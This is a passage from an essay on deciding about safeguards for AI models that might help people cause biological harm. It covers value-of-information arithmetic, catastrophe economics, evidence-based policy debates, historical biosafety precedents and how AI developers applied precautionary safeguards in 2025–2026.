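Choosing cautious values for each input would not have prevented any of these mistakes. Lord Kelvin could have used the most extreme temperatures consistent with his data and still left out radioactivity.

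Their main case is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth, for example by creating "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of their own kind. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put the risk at less than two in a billion per year, based on the survival of stars despite similar collisions caused by cosmic rays throughout the universe. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

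The published argument had a gap that went uncorrected for the collider's first five years. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because even in a universe where such disasters were common, anyone able to ask the question would be living on a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion may well have been right.

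Ord and colleagues thought more highly of the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, because it combined three arguments about black holes, each of which still applied if the one before it failed. But they considered it insufficient. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and a disaster might kill everyone on Earth, the total probability of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety case had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument for a figure that low.

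That last probability is the weakest part of their method because, as they admit, nobody knows what value to give it. People often reach true conclusions by faulty arguments, and a mistake in a proof that colliders are safe gives no particular reason to think they are deadly. The true value could be far below 0.15%. A higher value is easier to defend for an AI model that outscores virologists, because we already know how expert advice can help someone.

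Physicists have sometimes given much smaller figures. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. But if there is even a one in a trillion chance that the argument behind such a figure is wrong, and a one in a trillion chance of disaster if it is, the combined probability is 10⁻²⁴, which is ten million billion times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

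Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, uncertainty about an argument could lower a risk estimate as easily as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. The correction hardly matters for larger estimates. If the developer had calculated a 10% risk, the same allowance for a flaw would raise it only to 11%.

Their reasoning also applies to their own paper, which might be mistaken. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is mistaken and readers should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that the right estimate is one in a million. The combined estimate is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's.

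### When the worst cases take over

If a developer can never fully rule out a disaster, the possibility of a bad enough one might determine every decision. The loss of 1,000 in the first table is an average, so it could include a small chance of something much worse.

Suppose that releasing a model without safeguards carries a 0.1% chance of an outbreak with a loss of 1,000, and that each time the loss grows tenfold, the probability halves. Each larger size of outbreak then adds five times as much to the expected loss as the one before. Safeguards add a loss of 10 and prevent nine in ten of these outbreaks, and withholding the model still results in a loss of 60.

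| Worst outbreak the developer counts | Expected loss without safeguards | With safeguards | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 10.1 | No safeguards |
| 10,000 | 6 | 10.6 | No safeguards |
| 100,000 | 31 | 13.1 | Safeguards |
| 1 million | 156 | 25.6 | Safeguards |
| 10 million | 781 | 88.1 | Withhold |

The decision depends on the largest outbreak the developer includes in the calculation, even though the outbreaks in the last row have a probability of less than one in 10,000. If an outbreak ten times as bad were instead a hundredth as likely, the expected loss without safeguards would never exceed 1.12, and the choice of largest outbreak would not affect the decision. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get worse.

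The economist Martin Weitzman argued that fat tails are hard to avoid when people face a potentially unlimited catastrophe. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved what he called the dismal theorem, which works roughly as follows:

1. Nobody knows how widely future outcomes are spread, so people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations.
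2. The true spread might be larger than the estimate. Allowing for this makes extreme outcomes more likely, and turns even a thin-tailed bell curve into a fat-tailed distribution.
3. As people become poorer, each further loss hurts them more, and Weitzman assumed that this has no limit as they approach having nothing.
4. The harm then grows faster than its probability shrinks, so there is no limit to what society should give up today for one guaranteed extra unit of consumption in the future.

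No finite number of observations removes the problem, because most of them concern ordinary outcomes. Weitzman called the result a "generalized precautionary principle". He listed pandemics, biotechnology and runaway computer systems among the few dangers that might be comparable to climate change, although his intuition was that climate change was the most critical. He also warned against both replacing cost-benefit analysis with the theorem and ignoring the theorem when doing such analysis.

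William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, thought the theorem's assumptions were too strong. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines that deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 trillion. If losing everything is infinitely bad, as Taleb and colleagues assume about ruin, society should pay even if the probability of impact has a million zeros after the decimal point. Real societies accept tiny risks when preventing them is extremely expensive, so Nordhaus concluded that the harm assigned to a catastrophe should have a limit.

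Nordhaus also showed that fat tails alone don't produce the dismal result. In a simplified version, the result depends on how quickly severe losses become rarer and how sharply the value of an extra dollar rises as people get poorer. He studied economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found that severe ones were common, but became rarer quickly enough that the theorem would apply only if people were more averse to risk than economists normally observe. This is limited reassurance about a global catastrophe, since none of those countries experienced one.

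Nordhaus's most useful point for an AI developer is that the theorem leaves out policy choices. A terrible outcome matters to a decision only if the options change how likely or how bad it is. If no policy could stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect policy, however much harm they would do. The same is true of pandemics that would happen with or without the developer's model.

Nordhaus had made similar criticisms a year earlier. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, agreed that no society would pay an infinite amount, but replied that capping the harm replaces infinity with a large number that depends on the cap, as the outbreak table shows. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviewed the dispute and largely agreed with both. He found that most objections to the theorem fail once it is extended to cover real policy choices,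 but that the objection to unlimited harm succeeds. Society then has to decide how bad a catastrophe would be, which is partly an ethical question.

The number of people alive is a natural cap on the loss counted from a pandemic. People who also count everyone who might have lived afterwards will set the cap far higher. They may want to withhold an AI model that others would release with safeguards, even if both groups agree about every probability.

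### Pascal's mugging

A finite cap doesn't help much if it can be as high as anyone likes. Bostrom (2009) illustrates this in *Pascal's mugging*, a name he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. But the expected return is still 100 happy days, and the contents of the wallet are worth only one to him, so he hands it over.

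Pascal's arithmetic is correct, and the story involves no infinite values. If he had given a lower probability, the mugger could have promised more. Anyone who always minimises expected loss, with no limit on how large a loss can be, is open to the same trick. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* develops a version without magic, based on the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect the long-term future of humanity.

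Pascal has several ways to resist, all imperfect. He could say that larger promises are less believable, as he does earlier in the story when he doubts that the mugger has 20,000 livres. But to protect him completely, the probability must fall at least as fast as the promise grows, the same condition that keeps the outbreak ladder under control. He could also limit how much any outcome can matter, but then his decisions may depend on where he sets the limit. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates, and examines how far this would protect him.

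Another solution is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. Weitzman objected that such cut-offs are arbitrary. They also make the decision depend on how someone describes the danger. A hundred separate routes to a disaster, each with a probability of 0.9 in a million, would all fall below the threshold, although their combined probability is almost one in 10,000.

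Ord and colleagues acknowledged that their method can't completely exclude the possibility that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They answered that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two possibilities cancel out. This answer works when there is no plausible account of how the harm would happen, but it works less well for AI and biology, where both the harm and the benefit are plausible and someone has to estimate them.

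Safeguards on the untested model are worth adopting at a probability of about 1% of an ordinary, finite loss, so the case for them doesn't depend on Pascal's mugging, in which an enormous stake outweighs a tiny probability. An argument for withholding the model because of a one in a trillion chance of human extinction is much closer to Pascal's mugging.

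## Acting now or waiting for a measurement

The developer of the untested model could pay for a laboratory trial before choosing safeguards. Whether the trial is worthwhile depends on how likely its result is to change the decision, and on what happens to the model while the trial runs.

### What a trial is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning a result before deciding. It equals the expected loss of the best choice available now minus the expected loss if the developer chose after seeing the result.

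In the earlier loss table, releasing a model without safeguards has a loss of 1,000 if the model is dangerous and 0 if it is harmless. With safeguards, the losses are 100 and 10, and withholding the model has a loss of 60 in either case. If the probability of serious help is 2%, the expected loss is 20 without safeguards, 11.8 with them and 60 for withholding, so the developer should use safeguards.

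A perfect test would show whether the model gives serious help. The developer would withhold a dangerous model, losing 60, and release a harmless one without safeguards, losing nothing. With a 2% chance that the model is dangerous, the expected loss is 1.2. Perfect information is therefore worth 10.6, and no real study can be worth more than that to this developer.

A good trial might have 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. It has two possible results:

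- *The trial finds serious help* (a 6.5% chance). The estimate rises to about 25%. Safeguards are still the best choice, with an expected loss of 32.2.
- *The trial finds nothing* (a 93.5% chance). The estimate falls to 0.43%, below the break-even probability of 1.1%. The developer drops the safeguards, and the expected loss is 4.3.

The average is 6.1, so the trial is worth about 5.7. An alarming result would not change the choice, so all of that value comes from a reassuring one, which could free researchers from safeguards they don't need.

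A trial with 36% power, which is what Hong and colleagues had for detecting a doubling of the odds of success, would not help this developer decide. A null result would lower the estimate from 2% to 1.4%, still above the break-even point. Finding serious help would raise it to 13%, far below the 56% at which withholding becomes better. Either result would be evidence, but the developer would use safeguards in both cases. With these numbers, a trial needs about 48% power before a null result can change the decision.

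The value also depends on the estimate the developer starts with.

| Estimate before the trial | Best choice without a trial | Value of a trial with 36% power | Value of a trial with 80% power | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No safeguards | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5% | No safeguards | 1.1 | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| 2% | Safeguards | 0 | 5.7 | 10.6 |
| 10% | Safeguards | 0 | 1.0 | 13.0 |

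At 0.5%, even the weak trial is worth something, because an alarming result would persuade the developer to add safeguards. At 10%, perfect information is worth more than in any other row, but the good trial is worth very little, because a null result would lower the estimate only to 2.3% and the developer would still keep the safeguards.

If one unit of loss is $1 million, a trial with 80% power that cost $1.9 million, as Active Site's did, would pay for itself at 0.5% and 2% but not at 0.1% or 10%. This calculation covers only one developer's decision. If five other companies had similar models and faced the same choice, the trial could be worth six times as much, but a company paying for it alone would receive only a sixth of the benefit. METR suggests that companies could pool their contributions or that government institutes could run the trials. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding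 another model is straightforward once a team has recruited participants.

### How forecasters reacted to a real result

These calculations assume that people start with sensible estimates and revise them by Bayes' rule. The Forecasting Research Institute study of the large trial shows what 77 people did in practice.

Their median forecast of 27% success with AI was about five times the actual rate of 5.2%. Virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 40% with AI and 30% without it, while superforecasters expected 16% and 8%. The groups were small, with only 17 virologists, so the differences between groups could be due to chance. Still, it is surprising that the people with the most laboratory experience did not expect inexperience to be a greater obstacle.

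Without a measurement, most people had therefore overestimated what novices could do. Part of the error had nothing to do with AI, because the forecasts for the internet group were also too high. But the institute notes that benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected, so not every guess about AI needs to be lowered.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

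Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's result and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's result most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

A fall of a third matters. For an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, a drop of 0.1 percentage points means 100 fewer expected deaths in that year. But the fall is small compared with the earlier disagreement, and it would change a decision only for someone whose threshold for acting lay between the two figures. It should change the decision of a government that would act at 0.25%, but not of one that would act at 0.1%.

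The small change may have been reasonable. The outbreak question covered laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists, and a trial with novices provides little evidence about either. The null result was also fairly weak evidence, and the models tested would be three years old by 2028. The forecasters expected success with AI to rise modestly, to 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and to 11% if someone repeated it in 2030.

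Worse results would have changed the forecasters' estimates more. They gave a median outbreak risk of 0.7% for a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, and 1.3% if half of the AI group succeeded. Even then, a tenfold increase in laboratory success went with only about a fourfold increase in outbreak risk, so the forecasters evidently thought that much of the risk depended on other things.

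The second round of forecasts also covered a much narrower range than the first, which could make it easier for officials to agree on a policy. But the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's result, so some may have moved towards the group without learning anything about biology.

### When waiting keeps a choice open

A trial takes time, and some decisions made in the meantime are permanent. The French economist Claude Henry (1974) and Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, separately worked out how this affects a cost-benefit analysis. Their standard case is a wilderness that its owner wants to develop. If the owner leaves it alone this year, they can still build next year, but if they build now and later learn that the land was precious, they can't restore it. Leaving it alone therefore has an extra value that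 a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

Economists call the value of waiting to learn more quasi-option value. The OECD, an economic organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes it as what a decision-maker gains in information by putting off an irreversible commitment. It exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

Some AI releases are much easier to reverse than others. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter for every user at once. Other companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that people need to run the model. Nobody can undo publication, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Download sites can remove their copies, which hinders casual users, but a determined person can keep a copy or find one elsewhere. Users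 can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't make them install a safer version.

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model with a 0.5% chance of giving serious help. Because users can remove the safeguards, the developer treats publication as release without safeguards. The model will be in use for two years, the losses build up evenly over that time, and a trial with 80% power takes six months.

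| Plan | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 5.00 |
| Host the model with safeguards for six months, then publish regardless | 6.36 |
| Host it with safeguards during a six-month trial, then publish only if the result is reassuring | 4.04 |

Waiting is the best of the three plans if there is a trial, but a mistake if there isn't, because safeguards then burden users for six months and the developer learns nothing. The difference between the last two rows, about 2.3, is the quasi-option value. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) describes this as the value of learning conditional on preservation. The net advantage of waiting with a trial over publishing immediately is smaller, about 1.0, because the delay still burdens users.

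If the developer hosted the model instead of publishing its weights, it could run the model without safeguards from the first day and add them if the trial went badly. The expected loss would then be only 2.7. Someone can therefore reasonably demand more evidence before a model's weights are published than before the same model is hosted, even if they think it equally dangerous either way.

A developer can host the model with safeguards while waiting for evidence from a trial. At a 2% chance of serious help, doing this for the six-month trial and then acting on the result has an expected loss of 7.5. Withholding the model during the trial instead raises the expected loss to 19.6, which is worse than the 11.8 from using safeguards for the full two years without a trial.

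The simple example leaves out the limits on recalling a hosted model. Withdrawing it doesn't take back help an attacker has already received, and if thieves stole the weights, nobody could recall the model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft by December 2025, but they warned that companies' security might not withstand the most capable attackers.

Caution can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD's example is spending on equipment that has only one use. In medicine, a patient who dies while a treatment is delayed can't benefit from a later change of policy.

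Published weights also have benefits that a hosted model lacks. Researchers with little money can study and adapt them, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. If, in the example, six months of those benefits were worth more than about 1, the developer should publish immediately. Publication also adds less danger if people can already download an equally capable model, although Bengio and colleagues point out that many small increases in danger can add up to a large one.

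A developer can also choose something between hosting and full publication, such as giving the weights to a few research groups and then to progressively larger ones. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) found that some standard results need modifying when people can choose how much to develop, not just whether to. A staged release can reveal problems while few people have the model, but the developer can't take the weights back from those who have already received them.

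### Regular trials and safeguards built in advance

METR's proposal to run trials about twice a year, limited to models whose release a company can reverse, fits this reasoning. The essay makes exceptions where the danger between trials would be intolerable or the next trial is too far away.

Such trials are worth much more when their results arrive quickly. A result worth 5.7 at the start of a model's two-year life is worth about 4.3 if it arrives after six months and 1.4 after 18 months. When companies replace their models every few months, much of a trial's value comes from the evidence it provides about the next model. A regular series of trials is therefore more useful than a single large study, provided the trials use similar tasks.

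METR also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed. The essay distinguishes between when a company must start building safeguards and when they must work reliably. Filters for dangerous biology questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that waits for an alarming result before starting will have no safeguards ready when it gets one.

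Waiting for an alarming trial result before building safeguards would increase the expected loss. For the hosted model with a 0.5% chance of serious help, such a result would raise the estimate to 7.4%. The expected loss over two years would then be 16.7 with safeguards, 74 without them and 60 if the model were withheld. A company without safeguards would have to withdraw the model while it built them. If that took six months, the expected loss would be about 11 higher than if the safeguards had been ready.

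In this example, an alarming result has only about a 5% chance, so having safeguards ready is worth about 0.6 before anyone knows the result. That justifies building them early only if it adds little to their cost. METR expects early use to reduce some costs, because engineers can learn from attempts to break the filters and from customers whose legitimate questions the filters block.

The essay also recommends thinking ahead about which trial results would trigger the safeguards. A company that waits until after the trial can find a flaw in any study whose results it dislikes, and a trial is useless if the company will do the same thing whatever the results.

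### The argument over evidence-based policy

Governments face the same choice between acting and waiting, but they also have to decide who should produce the evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this choice between acting and waiting the "evidence dilemma" because rules made too early may be useless or harmful and then become entrenched, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. Their report recommends no policy.

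*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can prevent people from ever getting that evidence. One of its examples is California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Members of Congress who opposed the bill had written that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating weapons. That was true, but no one had yet run a large laboratory trial, so the lack of evidence was little help in judging the danger.

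Casper and colleagues compare such arguments to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns, which used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. They also explain that companies may avoid creating evidence because common legal advice warns businesses against writing down the dangers of their products, since a court could later see the documents. If AI companies follow this advice, evidence is more likely to be missing where it would show danger.

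The tobacco comparison only partly fits biological risk from AI. Tobacco companies denied a danger that many studies had found, whereas the one large laboratory trial of AI found no significant effect. Some AI companies have publicised the risk, though they may have commercial reasons to do so, since calling a model dangerous makes it sound powerful.

The most useful part of the paper is its distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by forbidding them to release a model. Process regulation governs how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register the model, assess its risks, let outsiders check the assessment and report serious incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt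 process rules, because these produce the missing knowledge and cost much less.

The invented numbers support this up to a point. At a 0.5% chance of serious help, safeguards aren't worth their cost, but a good trial is worth 3.1. A government could therefore be justified in requiring the trial but not the safeguards. At 0.1%, however, the trial is worth only 0.2, so even a process rule is justified only if there is some reason to suspect danger. A rule that companies could satisfy with a small, weak study might produce nothing useful. Registration is nearly free, but a small developer might not be able to afford a laboratory trial.

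Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for rules of this kind. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had fully met nine of them and the United States only one, by having a government AI institute. Bengio and colleagues report that several governments, including those of China, the EU and the US, have since begun introducing measures such as incident reporting, disclosure and whistleblower protection.

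One of the paper's main targets is a 2024 article by the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who wanted risks to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopted policies that would be hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues criticise it as vague and point out that five of its authors had commercial ties it did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to read the argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

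By 2025 Bommasani and a larger group of co-authors had moved much closer to their critics. They disclosed their company ties, acknowledged that industries had misused calls for evidence, and asked governments to help produce evidence faster. Their proposals included incentives for testing models before release, more public disclosure, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. They also favoured deciding in advance how to respond to each possible finding, so that people who disagree about when the evidence will arrive can still agree on what to do.

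The two sides now mostly agree that governments should obtain better evidence. They disagree more about restrictions that would be hard to undo, and neither gives a probability at which these would be justified. Bommasani's group also favours strengthening defences that are useful whether or not AI adds to the danger, such as checks by companies that sell biological materials. The case for such measures depends much less on what a laboratory trial would find.

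The virologist Angela Rasmussen is more sceptical of the whole field. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (2026), she calls the "scenarios" now common in biosecurity "speculative historical fiction about pathogens" and says people usually turn to them when they have no evidence. She is right that a scenario isn't evidence. Adding detail can make a story seem more convincing, but it also makes the story less likely to come true exactly as told. A scenario can still show which step to measure.

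Most of Rasmussen's post is a satire in which virology laboratories behave like AI companies, repeatedly letting dangerous creations escape while they regulate themselves. She complains partly that real virologists work under strict rules and AI companies don't, so she isn't arguing that the companies should be left alone. Someone who doubts the biological scenarios can still support outside oversight of AI companies.

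Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, takes the opposite view and wants several layers of defence in place before AI's ability to help make biological weapons becomes undeniable or somebody demonstrates it in an attack. She starts from the fact that scientists have already used AI to produce new viruses. Bengio and colleagues describe one such virus, which infects bacteria, not people. That work is laboratory evidence of what trained researchers can do with specialised AI tools, but it doesn't show that a chatbot helps a novice.

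### Recombinant DNA

Biologists faced this problem in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer or other diseases, but nobody had data on how likely this was.

In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and researchers largely complied. The following February, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments judged more dangerous, but that the most worrying experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines along these lines in 1976.

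The evidence that followed was mostly reassuring. Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of bacteria was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, even with added genes. Researchers also tested the risk directly by exposing mice to bacteria that carried a mouse virus's DNA, which proved far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978 and continued over the next few years, until most experiments needed only basic precautions.

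The handling of recombinant DNA research in the 1970s is close to the plan in which a developer hosts a model with safeguards while a trial runs. The full pause lasted only about seven months, the rules that followed were strict at first, and harmless or well-contained experiments could answer much of the question of how dangerous the research was. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter calling for the pause and later regretted it as an overreaction. But the data that made the fears look exaggerated mostly came after the pause, so they don't show that pausing was a bad decision at the time.

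Provisional rules can last a long time. In August 2026, almost 50 years after the NIH first issued the guidelines, it published a draft policy to replace them. According to the NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the new policy would extend oversight from altered DNA to all biohazards and remove unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk research. The public had until 19 October to comment. The policy would apply to institutions that receive NIH money, so it would not cover many private companies.

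AI developers would find it harder to repeat what the biologists did. In 1974 relatively few laboratories could use the technique, and their scientists knew one another and depended on the same funders. AI companies compete for customers and investors, and more of them can build capable models. The biologists were also mainly worried about accidents, which they could study by observing bacteria, but such experiments can't measure how many people want to misuse an AI model.

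### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are a harder case because the experiment that would settle how dangerous they are would itself be dangerous. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but life relies almost entirely on one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made, would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might escape many of the natural defences of people, animals and plants, and might spread unchecked.

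They thought creating one was probably at least a decade away, and some of them had previously hoped to do it. They recommended that nobody create one unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders not support work towards it. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, as the Wingspread statement does.

The only conclusive way to learn whether a mirror bacterium would be dangerous is to make one and see what it does. If there were a 10% chance that it was dangerous and a 1% chance that it would escape during the test, the test would have a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster. Hardly any knowledge would be worth that risk when the disaster could affect most life on Earth. Scientists can still study individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce, and see how the immune system reacts to them. Those results are proxy evidence, so some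 uncertainty will remain however much of this work they do.

Forbidding mirror bacteria also deprives people of unusually little. No one depends on them, and chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living mirror cell. Withholding an AI model deprives people of much more, because hundreds of millions of people already use AI models, some of them for medical research.

Researchers can use harmless tasks to study whether AI helps novices in the lab, so this question is like the one about recombinant DNA. The question of whether AI makes a biological catastrophe more likely is closer to the one about mirror bacteria. A government that waits for an attack before acting is relying on an experiment it would never approve. A developer that publishes a model's weights to find out whether anyone misuses them is doing the same.

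## How AI developers have decided without laboratory proof

Since 2025 the leading AI companies have repeatedly chosen safeguards for a new model without a laboratory trial showing what people could do with it. Some added strong protections while admitting that they had not shown the model to be dangerous. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model did not reach CB-2, the company's higher biological threshold, but expanded its protections anyway.

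### Who has to prove what

Under a rule-in standard, safeguards apply once someone has shown that a model is dangerous, while under a rule-out standard they apply until someone has shown that it isn't. Proof is never complete, so each standard needs a cut-off. For example, a company might add safeguards above an 80% probability of serious help under rule-in, and above 5% under rule-out. Both standards lead to the same decision for a model at 2% or 90%, but only rule-out requires safeguards for an untested model at 10%.

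Suppose there are 100 models like that one, and ten of them would give attackers serious help. Under rule-in, all 100 go without safeguards, including the ten dangerous ones. Under rule-out, all 100 have safeguards, which needlessly burden the users of the 90 harmless models. With the invented losses used earlier (1,000 for a dangerous model without safeguards, 100 for one with them, and 10 for safeguards on a harmless model), the total loss is 10,000 under rule-in and 1,900 under rule-out. Rule-in would have the lower total loss only if safeguards on each harmless model caused a loss of more than 100.

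Under a rule-in standard, a company that never runs a trial never has to add safeguards, and the burden of proof falls on regulators and outside researchers, who have less access to the model. Under a rule-out standard, the company has to produce reassuring evidence or accept the safeguards, so it has a reason to pay for a trial, but also to choose one that is easy to pass. A rule-out standard is therefore only as strict as its rules about which studies count. For example, a null result from a study with 20% power would only lower the 10% estimate to 8.6%, which is still too high to rule out the risk.

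### The decisions of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under a policy that sorted models into AI Safety Levels. Level 3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached this threshold. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4, so it applied the Level 3 protections.

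In the planning trial described earlier, people with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 would add significant risk. The result was below 2.8, but too close to it for a small trial to settle whether the risk was acceptable. Under a rule-in standard, this result would not have triggered any action.

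Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day as Opus 4 without the Level 3 protections, and it ruled out the need for Level 4 for both models. It also said it might loosen the protections on Opus 4 if further testing showed the model was below the threshold. Anthropic applied the safeguards before they were clearly necessary partly to learn from their use and reduce the inconvenience to customers.

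OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. On 17 July it released ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, and described its decision as precautionary. In April it had judged o3 to be below the threshold. In August it gave the same precautionary reason for treating GPT-5's reasoning model as High.

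OpenAI also published the weights of a model called gpt-oss that August, a release it could not reverse. Before publication, it trained a version to be as capable in biology as possible, and judged that even this version fell short of High. The evidence came from tests on a computer, where the model generally did worse than o3. Confidence in the release therefore depended partly on the earlier judgement about o3, which OpenAI had also made without a large laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues later included o3 in such a trial, but they published the results six months after OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights.

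Google DeepMind uses an early-warning level set below its threshold. In August 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model reached that level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google added protections as a precaution, although it had not established that the model had reached the threshold itself. In November it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold, because the model generally did not give instructions new or complete enough to help attackers significantly.

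These companies had similar evidence and mostly added safeguards, but they recorded their uncertainty differently. OpenAI put ChatGPT Agent in the higher category, Google left its model's category undecided, and Anthropic reported that it could not rule out the higher category for its model. Counting only the models officially above a threshold would give a misleading picture of how worried each company was.

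The categories have not become much easier to apply to more recent models. In April 2026, Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would pose a high risk without safeguards. In November, OpenAI still had no agreed threshold for concerning results in the simulated laboratory it used to test GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Anthropic's move towards overall risk

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the risk chapter in the Mythos Preview system card, the new policy puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports covering all its models and a system card for each new one. It had concluded that tests may not cleanly separate safe models from dangerous ones, and that a company could spend a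 long time in a "zone of ambiguity".

An overall assessment can include things that a capability threshold leaves out, such as how well the safeguards work and how many people might attempt an attack. A more capable model with better safeguards may add less risk than its predecessor. But an overall assessment leaves a company more room to explain away an unwelcome result than a threshold does, because with a threshold the company commits to a response before it knows the result.

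Developers' descriptions of risk can be vague. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons, with its safeguards in place, as "low, but still not negligible", without attaching a probability. A government willing to accept a one in 100,000 annual chance of catastrophe, but not a one in 1,000 chance, could not tell from this description whether the risk was acceptable.

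The policy also affects what the company measures. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. It may also spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the necessary safeguards are already in place. This makes sense for the company, since a trial that can't change its decision has no value to it. But a government or a rival developer with weaker safeguards might have decided differently after seeing the result, and nobody will learn whether a model could safely have had fewer restrictions.

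Anthropic still uses thresholds, but their definitions can change. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons (CB-2), so two models that fell short of CB-2 in different months may not have faced exactly the same test.

### Four judgements about Mythos

Anthropic treated Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities (serious help with known weapons), but judged that it did not reach CB-2 (replacing the rare expertise needed for novel weapons). It reached the same conclusions about Mythos 5 in June, but found the CB-2 judgement much less clear. It then restricted access to biology research that could be used for good or harm more than it had for weaker models.

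Anthropic's CB-1 judgement of Mythos 5.1 is a cautious decision, but a reader of the summary in September's system card could easily mistake it for a finding. In the summary, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities. In the detailed discussion, however, it writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as if they did. After presenting the automated tests, it says only that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold.

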